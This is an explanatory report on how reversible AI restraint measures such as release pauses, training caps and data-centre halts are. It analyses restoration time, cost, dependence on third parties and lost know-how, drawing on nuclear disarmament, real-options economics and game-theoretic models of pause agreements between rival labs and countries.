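# How reversible are AI restraint measures? Time, cost, dependence on others and loss of know-how

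## What is an AI restraint measure, and what would undoing it restore?

An AI restraint measure is a deliberate decision to do less AI development, deployment or building than one could. For example, a company may hold back a finished model, or a government may forbid new data centers. A lab that trains less because it ran out of money or chips is not exercising restraint, since it had no choice. Most restraint measures are expected to be temporary. By July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that a security breach involving the company's own AI agents forced it to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, its competitor Anthropic delayed training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The reversibility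 of a measure is how easily an actor can restore what it gave up.

### The stages, and the measure that stops each

AI development begins with data centers, buildings that house many thousands of specialized chips along with their power supply and cooling. The chips, data centers and electricity are together called compute.

Developers then use the compute to train a model, a large network of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and post-training, which needs less compute but a lot of human labor. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached.

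Companies usually use a finished model internally before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their unreleased models. Some models are only ever used internally, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. Release gives outsiders access, either through the developer's servers or by letting anyone download the weights. A developer can switch off its servers, but it can't recall weights that others have copied. Selling in a particular country is a further step, with its own laws, licenses and customers, so a model can be on sale in one country but not in a neighboring one.

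Four restraint measures correspond to these stages.

| Measure | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing releases | Offering new models to outsiders | Training, and use inside the company |
| Capping training runs | Training above a set limit | Smaller runs, and sales of existing models |
| Halting data center construction | Adding compute | Training and sales on the chips already installed |
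| Leaving a market | Sales in one country or region | Everything elsewhere |

None of the four directly targets internal use, though some proposals do. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This rule would slow development of the next model, so it is closest to a training cap. The paper's other options show how much a cap can vary. One would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on running models for outside customers and 25% on openly published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another would set the customers' share at 100%, which would stop frontier training completely while the data centers stayed busy and revenue kept coming in. A release pause does nearly the opposite, since it holds back new products but lets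 research continue.

This is why the word "pause" causes confusion. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how forecasters and activists debating an AI pause in 2023 could not agree on what they meant by it. "Pacing", the more recent term, is also ambiguous. AI Futures Project includes a complete temporary stop among its ways to pace the frontier, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting model training.

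### Ending a measure and restoring what it stopped

Undoing a measure takes two steps. Revocation ends the measure, and restoration then restarts or rebuilds whatever had stopped. The OECD NEA (2020), an intergovernmental nuclear agency, similarly separates the reversibility of decisions about a nuclear waste repository from the retrievability of the waste. A government could quickly reverse a decision to bury waste and still have to retrieve the canisters from deep underground.

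Revocation can be the harder of the two. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on aboveground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, expected the question of when to lift it to become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. Both worries concern politics rather than chips or engineers, so a country could keep every data center in working order and still find that no politician wants to sign the order to restart.

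Some proposals try to set the conditions for lifting a restraint in advance. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities stops certain work, other developers stop related work, and all of them resume only on reaching certain safety thresholds. These thresholds determine when the developers can resume, but not how long they would then need to get back to where they were.

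"Where they were" is ambiguous too, because an actor might want back any of four things:

- permission to act
- the activity itself
- the capacity behind the activity, meaning the chips, staff and suppliers
- its relative position, meaning its standing against rivals

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival. This is a realistic lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage from November 2026 in which Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The lab stops all model development on March 1. On June 1 its board votes to start again, which restores permission the same day. Engineers load the last saved copy of the half-trained model, check the machines and have the run going by the middle of June,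 so the activity takes two weeks to return. Capacity takes longer, because during the stop the lab let the lease on a fifth of its chips lapse and eight experienced engineers left. It replaces the chips in August and has more or less replaced the engineers by November.

The rival kept working through all three of those months, so the lab that was two months ahead is now one month behind. If both move at the same speed from then on, the lab will stay one month behind, even if it fully restores its own staff and machines.

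A little arithmetic makes the condition explicit. Let *L* be the lab's lead before the stop, *s* the length of the stop, and *c* the progress it makes up afterwards, all in months, with a rival that keeps a steady pace. The lead afterwards is

*L* − (*s* − *c*).

The term in brackets is the residual delay, which is how much later the lab reaches a milestone than it would have without the measure, after any catching up. In the example *c* is zero, so the lead is 2 − 3 = −1 month. If the lab had stopped only its big training run and kept its researchers at work, *c* might be 2.5, and the lead would shrink only to 1.5 months.

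Catching up on that scale is plausible when research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) models Anthropic's six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The formula covers only technical progress, not the loss of customers who signed long contracts with the rival in April, and a faster training run in July does not win them back.

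Whether a measure is reversible depends on what undoing it is supposed to restore. A company that tells its investors a stop is fully reversible may mean that it can regain permission to resume the work, while the investors take it to mean that the company can regain its lead over competitors.

### Four dimensions of difficulty

Once there is a target, the difficulty of regaining it has four dimensions.

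- **Time to restore** is the interval from revocation until the actor regains the stated target.
- **Cost to restore** is the extra spending the actor needs after revocation to regain the target, leaving aside income it lost while the measure was in force.
- **Third-party dependence** is the extent to which restoring needs the consent, supply or custom of parties the actor does not control.
- **Decay of tacit capacity** is the loss of ability that lives in people's practice and teamwork and that documents do not fully record.

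A measure can be easy to reverse in one of these respects and hard in another. A lab that gave up its rented chips might get equivalent ones within days if it outbids every other customer, which would be very expensive. A company that left a country might need only a new license with a trivial fee, but the decision would rest entirely with a regulator that may be slow to grant it. Or a lab might have the money, the chips and every consent, and still lose months to failed training runs because the people who knew how to rescue them now work somewhere else.

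Lost know-how belongs in its own category because it is harder to estimate in advance, although one could argue that it matters only because relearning takes time and money. A planner can look up the price of a chip or the length of a permit procedure before the measure starts, but there are no such figures for what a team knows. The loss may also grow for as long as the measure lasts, and an actor that tracks only its budget and permits would probably notice it late.

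The four-part scheme is this report's own, and no published scheme appears to score AI restraint measures on all four dimensions together. The closest schemes come from other fields. The University of York's description of a research project on nuclear disarmament mentions earlier work that ranked disarmament steps by the time, cost and difficulty of rearming. Time and cost apply directly to AI restraint measures. "Difficulty" is broader and could include dependence on others and loss of know-how, among other things.

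Another precedent, from economics, is Verbruggen's (2013) *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, which proposes three variables: how long the effects last, what revoking costs, and substitutability, meaning whether the replacement must be identical or need only do the same job. He defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore how well a system performs. This definition suits AI because a lab that loses a half-trained model and then trains another just as good has lost time and money, but would not still be worse off a year later.

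Disarmament, where the subject is decades older, has no agreed standard to borrow either. Wilton Park's conference report *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2022) states that irreversibility has no common definition in that field, and *Approaching irreversibility in global nuclear politics* finds that different actors have used the word in conflicting ways. For AI, even basic inputs are missing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how long an actor would need, from different starting points, to build an AI data center or reach a given level of model capability.

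### A matter of degree, with two parties pulling on it

Most measures are only partly reversible. With enough years and money an actor can rebuild almost any capacity, but almost nothing substantial can be restored immediately and at no cost. Verbruggen accordingly describes degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end point. Writers on disarmament have mostly moved to a spectrum as well, and some have built scales for it. A measure's reversibility can also change while it is in force: a three-year halt in construction affects builders very differently from a three-week one. It also differs between the parties affected, since a developer can resume a halted project even if the halt has bankrupted its local contractor.

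There is a separate dispute over how reversible a measure should be. For example, New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* casts doubt on the idea that irreversible disarmament is good in itself. The two sides of a negotiation clearly want different things.

AI restraint resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which all parties would do better by holding back together but each is tempted to press on alone. An actor that stops first risks being the only one to stop, so it wants to be able to resume. Lifland's recommendation depends on that ability. Under it, the United States should pause AI research and development to buy time and show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race.

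A rival deciding whether to match a lab's stop wants assurance that the stop will last. If the first lab can restart within an afternoon, the rival takes a real risk by stopping too and gets very little in return. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint about the companies' temporary slowdowns in an interview with Fortune (2026). He asked for predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

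Arms control negotiators have faced this conflict for decades. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) describes how states want limits on their adversaries to last but also want room to respond if the world changes. The usual compromise is a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States invoked one in 2001 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and North Korea invoked one in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The study compares six agreements and finds that the more flexible ones were more resilient. This is weak evidence, because the six case studies are short and were chosen for their variety. The causation could also run the other way, since states with good relations may find it easier both to accept flexible agreements and to keep them.

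The same study mentions a definition that might ease the conflict. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification considers irreversibility adequate when a country cannot go back on its commitment without the observing country finding out. By that definition, a lab may keep the ability to undo a restraint measure, provided others would notice when it started to do so. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to AI companies could provide that kind of visibility. The time needed to undo the measure then limits how much warning a counterpart can get. If a restart takes three months and evaluators report it on the first day, the counterpart has most of those three months to respond. A restart that takes an afternoon leaves almost no time to respond, however good the evaluators are.

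## How is the time to restore measured?

Specialists in nuclear disarmament have worked on this problem longest. They estimate how quickly a country that gave up its weapons could rebuild them. A lab that slows its AI work has to make the same kind of estimate, though it may hope for a short time rather than the long one disarmament specialists usually hope for.

Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a report for the London research organization VERTIC, describe five end states for a disarmed country. Each one includes everything in the one before:

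1. The country takes its warheads apart and stops making fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) for weapons.
2. It destroys the pits, which are the shaped cores of fissile material from the old warheads.
3. It destroys all its weapons-usable uranium and plutonium and lets inspectors monitor its nuclear sites.
4. It gives up every plant that can enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, including civilian ones.
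5. It gives up all nuclear facilities, down to the power reactors.

The authors then consider an invented country with 129 warheads. If it has only taken the warheads off its missiles and aircraft, which falls short of even the first end state, it can put them back within hours or days. If it has closed every nuclear facility, they expect rearmament to take several years but probably no more than a decade. They base the upper figure on how long existing nuclear powers took to develop weapons in dedicated military programs. They mostly rank the end states between these extremes without estimating how long rearmament would take from each.

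Closing a facility delays rearmament only if the country lacks a stock of whatever the facility makes. Closing a pit factory causes no delay if the country has enough finished pits in storage, but a country with plenty of uranium and no pits would have to rebuild the factory first. Civilian industry can also shorten the delay, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can make weapons material if its operators run the same process for longer.

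The time it takes to impose a measure is separate from the time it takes to undo it. Destroying plutonium is slow, and in the meantime the country could put the remaining pits back into warheads. Cliff and colleagues discuss a stopgap from the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn, who proposed pushing steel wire into the hollow pits through their narrow filling tubes. In principle this could disable thousands of warheads in a few weeks, but a country would have to cut open and remake each pit to undo it.

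### Estimates for each step

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) treats time as one of four criteria for irreversibility, along with cost, difficulty and the likelihood that someone would detect an attempt to reverse disarmament, according to *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025).

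Mayhew and his co-authors, writing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, go further than VERTIC by estimating how long a country would need to reverse each of nine technical steps.

| Step | Estimated time to reverse |
|---|---|
| Take warheads off missiles and aircraft | Fairly easy to reverse; no figure |
| Monitor stored warheads and pits | Technically easy to reverse; no figure |
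| Destroy the pits | Months to a year with a working pit factory, otherwise years |
| Stop making pits | Months or years for 10 to 100 pits, and perhaps as long again for the weapons |
| Destroy or disable pit factories | Several years |
| Convert fissile material into unusable forms | At least two to five years |
| Destroy military enrichment and reprocessing plants and plutonium reactors | About five years, or less with a large civil industry |
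| Stop funding weapons design laboratories | No figure |
| Destroy all enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civil ones | Five to ten years, perhaps longer |

These figures are expert judgments. Adam Bernstein, who spent his career at two US national laboratories, did the technical analysis, drawing partly on VERTIC's five end states. Some of the figures can be checked against history. The Manhattan Project, for example, produced the first bombs in about four years, starting with almost no nuclear infrastructure. The estimates cover only technical obstacles. The authors think political and legal barriers could matter just as much, but find their effect on timing harder to quantify.

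Any such estimate also needs a defined end point. Unless they specify otherwise, Mayhew and colleagues count a country as rearmed once it has produced ten or more weapons. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary and say that a country would need less time to build just a few. One exception is the last row, where five to ten years is the time needed for a few dozen weapons, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

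The times in the rows can't be added up either. The authors expect the steps to be much harder to reverse in combination than separately, but a country that had lost both its pit factories and its enrichment plants could rebuild them at the same time. The total delay would depend on which jobs had to wait for others.

### From a list of tasks to a number of months

The critical path method, a standard tool in project planning, can be used to calculate the time to restore. Planners list every task between the starting point and the target, how long each takes, and which tasks can't begin until others are finished. The time needed is the length of the longest chain of tasks that must happen one after another, because all the other tasks can be done alongside it.

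In a hypothetical example, a government lifts a cap on training runs after a year. During that year, a lab gave up some of its chips and lost some of its engineers. Its target is a finished model as capable as the one it had planned to train.

| Task | Weeks | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Lease and install replacement chips | 10 | Nothing |
| Hire engineers and bring them up to speed | 8 | Nothing |
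| Prepare the training data | 6 | Nothing |
| Small test runs | 4 | Chips, engineers and data |
| Main training run | 12 | Test runs |
| Post-training and safety tests | 6 | Main training run |

The tasks add up to 46 weeks of work, but the first three can run in parallel. The longest chain starts with the chips and takes 10 + 4 + 12 + 6 = 32 weeks, so that is the time to restore.

The method also shows which delays matter. If the lab prepares its data in three weeks instead of six, it saves no time, because it is still waiting for chips. If it gets the chips in five weeks instead of ten, it saves only two weeks, because it then has to wait for engineers. The same applies to anything the lab preserves while the cap is in force. Keeping all its chips would cut the total to 30 weeks, and keeping the engineers as well would cut it to 28. VERTIC's point about stored pits applies here too. A stock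 that survives the measure removes a task from the list, but it saves time only if that task was delaying the rest.

The time to restore starts at revocation, so it leaves out the weeks officials spend deciding whether to lift the cap. An estimate of how soon the model could exist has to include those weeks. If the government took five weeks to decide, the lab would have its model 37 weeks after the question first came up.

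### The clock set by rivals

All of this concerns what an actor can do with its own staff and machines. If it wants to restore its lead over a rival, the time also depends on how fast the rival is moving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

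The follower makes progress in two ways. One is its own research. The other is diffusion, meaning that knowledge developed by the leader spreads to the follower. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and fades as the follower gets close. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, and the gap is *G* when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

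*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Suppose the follower had been keeping pace six months behind the leader, with about 80% of its progress coming from diffusion. The formula then gives 12 months for the follower to catch up once the leader halts, compared with six if it had relied entirely on its own research. A follower that mostly learns from the leader slows down when the leader stops producing anything new to learn from, so the leader stays ahead for longer than its six-month lead suggests.

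The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, however. Gan takes it and the six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then works out how much diffusion would make the two consistent. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion would have to account for 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured.

In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks as a pause goes on. Both countries stop improving their AI models, but Gan assumes that their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waits until month 12, it has far more chips and needs only 8.61 months, and if it waits until month 24, it needs 5.74. The capability gap stays the same throughout, so comparing the two countries' AI models would not reveal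 that the catch-up time had shrunk.

Under an agreement, the time available to catch a cheat and respond is the catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart. Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time. A government that cheats and is caught in time gets 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.

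The shorter the available time, the more intensive the monitoring has to be to reach 32%, and the more it costs. Neither government will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. Using Gan's figure for the cost, the required monitoring costs 1.5 when the available time is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

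The figure of 18.9 months holds only if the leader can resume work as soon as it catches the follower cheating. If restarting takes one month, the agreement is supportable only until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. Each month of restart time shortens the life of the agreement by about four months. Even someone who wants a pause to last therefore has a good reason to keep it easy to undo.

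The exact dates are much less reliable than the mechanism, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and the dates are very sensitive to them. Halving the monitoring cost moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the limit is month 10.9. A follower that is six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and no gains from diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost. Gan also tries the much higher catastrophe risks of the underlying scenario, where an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather stay paused than answer a breakout with a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible at first. An agreement can be supported only from month 6.1 to month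 10.4.

The catch-up time shrinks because compute keeps growing while the models stay frozen. Some version of this effect would presumably occur in a pause that let data center construction continue, but halting construction too would weaken it.

### Breakout time as a rule for pauses

Arms control experts use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to get a weapon, starting from what it is currently allowed to have. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more.

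Some supporters of an AI pause would write its rules in the same way. They would set the limit on AI development so that a skilled, well-funded team starting at the limit would still need at least two or three years to build something gravely dangerous. A conventional cap, by contrast, forbids models above a certain capability or training runs above a certain amount of compute. The margin is wide because the estimates are poor. If an expected three years turned out to be one, governments would still have a year to react.

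A fixed cap is easier to check, since inspectors can count chips but can't directly observe a breakout time. However, the same cap provides less protection as compute grows. AI progress may also accelerate as models take over more of the research. In Gan's scenario, a country working at full speed needs 18 months to get from the first milestone to the second, but the first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Freezing models halfway would therefore leave a breakout time of only about three months. In uranium enrichment, most of the work also goes into the early stages.

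On those numbers, a capability cap alone could not meet a two-year minimum, even if set at the first milestone. The parties would also have to reduce the compute available to each developer or delete the weights of their most capable models, and supporters of the idea accept both. A rule set in months would then have to tighten over time as chips and algorithms improve.

These steps would make the restraint harder to undo for everyone, including developers with no intention of cheating. This is compatible with Gan's result about restart times, despite the apparent conflict, because the time to restart research is different from the time to gain a decisive lead. A country responding to a breakout needs to restart its research quickly, while its rival wants assurance that the country would then need a long time to gain such a lead. An agreement works best if it allows the quick restart but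 keeps progress from there to a dangerous lead slow. Keeping engineers at work on safety research might help them restart quickly, and limits on compute would help slow progress after that.

### What a single number of months hides

A long restoration time may be of little use to the other side if the work is concealed. If a secret project takes a year and is discovered in the eleventh month, the other side has only one month's warning. Mayhew and colleagues think new enrichment plants are very likely to attract attention because they take so long to build. They are less confident about pits, since 3D printing could let a country make small numbers of them cheaply and secretly. Inspectors also have to detect secret programs faster as the catch-up time shrinks. In Gan's model, uncovering a program within ten months is soon enough if it began on the first day of the pause, but too late if it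 began a year into the pause.

When task durations are uncertain, a single estimate built from their averages tends to be too short. Suppose two tasks run in parallel, and each is independently equally likely to take 8 weeks or 12. Each takes 10 weeks on average, but the next task has to wait for both. There is a three-in-four chance that at least one takes 12 weeks, so the average wait is 11 weeks. The error grows with more parallel tasks. An estimate that is too short causes trouble for a lab planning its own restart, whereas a government relying on a rival's breakout time gets into trouble if the estimate is too long.

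Finally, the time to restore depends on the target. Ten warheads would count for little beside today's arsenals, but even a handful could be decisive in a world without nuclear weapons, and a country could build a handful sooner than a large arsenal. Gan's result depends on a similar choice. He treats the leader's position as lost once the follower overtakes its frozen models, reasoning that even a temporary lead could be valuable. If the test were instead who reaches the second milestone first, the leader would keep its position in his main scenario. It would reach that milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster, even though the follower could cheat from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader could do nothing until the pause ended.

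## What does restoring cost, and when is it not worth paying?

A restraint measure can cost an actor money in three ways. While the measure is in force, the actor loses income because it can't sell what it is holding back. It may also spend money on staying ready, by keeping chips, staff and contracts that it isn't fully using. Once the measure ends, the actor pays the cost of restarting. Only this last expense counts as the cost to restore, though spending on readiness can reduce it.

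A company that reports a single figure for the cost of a pause doesn't show how hard the pause was to undo, since most of the figure may be lost income. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that first puts all its compute into safety research, then develops its models on the original schedule while the spare compute keeps going to safety. Customers get nothing until development ends, so they lose all the value they would have received over the first two years and 13% of the value over five years. Gan measures value to customers, but the lab's revenue would presumably suffer in a similar way, even if restarting were cheap.

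A company can also offset part of the cost of staying ready by giving its staff other useful work. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work such as pretraining to alignment projects during its current training delay, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company won't have to recruit them again if it wants them back on training, and it gets alignment research for their salaries in the meantime. The cost of staying ready is therefore only the part of the payroll that buys no other useful work.

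### Why a firm that left may stay out

Economists call spending a sunk cost if the spender can't get it back. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) points out that most investment is largely sunk. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) lists examples for a firm entering a new market, including market research, a distribution network, advertising and hiring. Leaving has sunk costs too, such as severance pay.

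The standard model of how these costs affect behavior comes from Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). In this model, a firm can start or stop producing whenever it likes but pays each time it switches, and the price of its product moves unpredictably. Sødal's *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (2001) works through the model with numbers from earlier studies. Production costs 20 a year, starting and stopping cost 144 each, and the interest rate is 5%. The price has no trend and a volatility of 5% a year.

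If switching were free, the firm would produce whenever the price was above 20. But starting costs 144, and interest on that is 7.2 a year, so the firm needs a price of at least 27.2 to break even. Stopping also costs 144, so a firm already producing should accept losses of up to 7.2 a year before it stops, which gives an exit price of 12.8.

Uncertainty pushes the two prices further apart. If the firm starts at 27.2 and the price then falls, it has spent the 144 for nothing. If it waits, it gives up very little profit and can still start later, so it does best to wait until the price reaches 31.85. Similarly, a firm that is already producing keeps going in case the price recovers, and stops only when the price falls to 10.94. Between 10.94 and 31.85, the firm continues whatever it was already doing.

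Now suppose the price is 25, high enough for the firm to keep producing, but a government orders it to stop for a year. When the government lifts the order, the price is still 25, but the firm won't pay to come back unless the price reaches 31.85. It stays out even though the order has ended and the market hasn't changed. This persistence is called hysteresis.

Even small sunk costs can leave a gap between the prices at which a firm should start and stop. With starting and stopping costs of 1 instead of 144, interest alone would put the two prices at 20.05 and 19.95, but the firm does best to start at 21.21 and stop at 18.88. More uncertainty widens the gap. With the original costs and volatility of 20% a year, the firm waits until the price reaches 48.82 to start and 7.46 to stop. A government that lifts an AI restraint but might reimpose it creates similar uncertainty, and some companies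 would probably wait to see whether the change lasts. Pindyck stresses the importance of stability and credibility for governments that want firms to invest.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, notes that they commonly wait to invest until prices are well above long-run average cost, and absorb losses for long periods before they leave. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with capacity decisions at Canadian copper mines. The theory explains the size and timing of the investments well, and the test rejects the simpler rule that firms invest whenever expected returns exceed costs.

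Unlike copper mines, AI labs have a few close rivals who could take the opportunity while they wait. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that a firm should commit only when it would lose more by waiting than it expects to gain from new information. In a race where labs are a few months apart, a frontier lab would lose a lot by waiting, so it would probably resume training as soon as it could. A company seems more likely to stay out of a mid-sized foreign market even after the reason for leaving is gone, because it can live without the income and would have to pay for an office, staff and compliance work again.

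Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, models research projects with unpredictable outcomes and finds that firms may drop them quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while they still expect a profit, but remain slow to start them. If that holds for AI, a lab might use a pause to drop its more speculative projects and then be slow to revive them.

### Mothballing or abandoning

In Dixit's model, a firm is either in the market or out of it. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck add a middle state, mothballing, in which the firm stops producing but pays for upkeep so that it can restart more cheaply. In *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, Martin and Brandão apply this version to drillships, which oil companies rent by the day. After oil prices crashed in 2014, owners had far more ships than customers, and by December 2018 they had laid up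 52 of the world's 109 drillships.

In the study, a new drillship costs about $346.5 million. A mothballed one costs about $5.5 million a year to maintain and $60 million to reactivate, and scrapping it brings in about $31 million. The model then calculates the daily rental rate at which each decision becomes worthwhile.

| Decision | Daily rate |
|---|---|
| Buy a new ship | Above about $384,000 |
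| Reactivate a mothballed ship | Above about $203,000 |
| Mothball a working ship | Below about $69,000 |
| Scrap a mothballed ship | Below about $61,000 |

A working ship costs $125,000 a day to run, so its owner makes money when the rate is $150,000 a day. The owner of a mothballed ship leaves it idle at that rate, because bringing it back is worthwhile only once the rate reaches $203,000. Mothballing still makes a return to service far more likely than scrapping does, because after scrapping the rate has to reach $384,000.

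Only a moderate rise in costs would make scrapping the ship better than mothballing it: upkeep going from $5.5 million a year to more than about $7 million, or reactivation from $60 million to more than about $85 million. Mothballing also makes sense only if the annual volatility of rental rates is above roughly 30%, because otherwise a recovery is too unlikely to justify the upkeep. An AI lab has the further problem that chips left idle for two years have to compete with newer ones, whereas a drillship changes little in that time.

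Owners can also choose how ready to keep an idle ship. Warm stacking keeps it running with a reduced crew, which costs more each month but makes the restart cheaper. In cold stacking, owners send the whole crew home. For a lab under a training cap, warm stacking might mean keeping the cluster powered and the training team on smaller experiments, while cold stacking might mean letting the leases expire and laying off the team. A company leaving a country can similarly keep an option to buy its business back.

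### The break-even length of a stop

An invented example shows how a lab might choose. Staying ready costs it $5 million a month, after which it can restart at practically no expense. If it lets its cluster and team go, a cold restart costs $90 million. For a stop of *m* months, readiness is cheaper if

5*m* < 90, or *m* < 18.

So staying ready to resume is worth the cost only if the lab expects the stop to last less than 18 months. Lost income doesn't affect this, because the lab loses it either way.

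The break-even length depends heavily on the monthly cost of readiness. If the otherwise idle team can do safety research worth $2 million a month to the lab, the net cost falls from $5 million a month to $3 million, and the break-even length rises from 18 months to 30.

The lab should also count only future costs when deciding whether to stay ready. Suppose it has spent $60 million on readiness in the first year of the stop. If it expects the stop to last another 12 months, it should stay ready, because a further $60 million is less than the $90 million cost of restoring. If it expects another 24 months, staying ready would cost a further $120 million, so it should let its readiness lapse. Its total cost would then be $150 million, compared with $90 million if it had done so on the first day.

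A lab that doesn't know how long a stop will last can stay ready to restart for 18 months and then give up its readiness. If the stop ends sooner, this is the cheapest choice. If it continues past 18 months, the lab pays $90 million for readiness and $90 million for the restart, which is twice the minimum, no matter how much longer the stop lasts. A government can remove this uncertainty by announcing the length of a measure in advance, provided labs believe it. An open-ended measure gives labs more reason to dismantle what they would need to restart, so it may be harder to undo than a fixed one that lasts just as long.

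### What the ability to undo is worth

Readiness can save money on a restart that the lab was going to make anyway. It has a further value if the lab may learn something that changes its mind. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described this value in 1974. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument using the example of a tract of land that its owner can preserve or develop. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn later whether it was a good idea.

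The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Say it considers the model equally likely to be harmless, in which case publication is eventually worth 100, or harmful, in which case it does damage of 80. In a year it will know which. Publishing now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10 on average. If the developer waits, it publishes only a harmless model, which is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. The difference of 40 is the option value. In general, if *B* is the uncertain benefit and doing nothing is worth zero, the option value is

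E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0),

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. It can't be negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before.

The developer should wait unless publishing a year earlier brings in more than 40 during that year. If it instead offers the model through its own servers, it doesn't need to wait. It can collect the first year's benefits, switch the servers off if the model proves harmful, and still expect 50 from then on. Being able to undo the release is worth 40. This ability would be worth nothing if no information were coming, since the developer would face the same gamble a year later. Fisher shows that its value is mathematically the same as the value of postponing an investment in Dixit and Pindyck's theory, so it also explains why the firm in Sødal's example waits for 31.85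 when 27.2 would cover its costs.

Option value counts in favor of whichever course is easier to undo, which may not be restraint. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, makes this point about pollution. Damage to an ecosystem can be permanent, which is a reason to regulate before the facts are known. Regulation also has sunk costs, such as equipment that firms have to scrap, which are a reason to wait. In his first model, where all the costs of the policy are sunk, greater uncertainty about future damage raises the level of damage at which a government should act.

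Restraining AI can cause losses that can't be recovered, such as dispersed teams and stopped building projects. So can leaving it unrestrained, if strangers copy a model's weights or businesses come to rely on a product. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume that a technology can't be scaled back once it has spread. If so, restraint now preserves the option of halting later. They recommend a cap on how fast the technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. If a halt would itself do lasting damage, their argument must account for that too.

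The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* considers the opposite case, in which regulators discover harms only by watching people use AI. Learning this way generally favors faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time.

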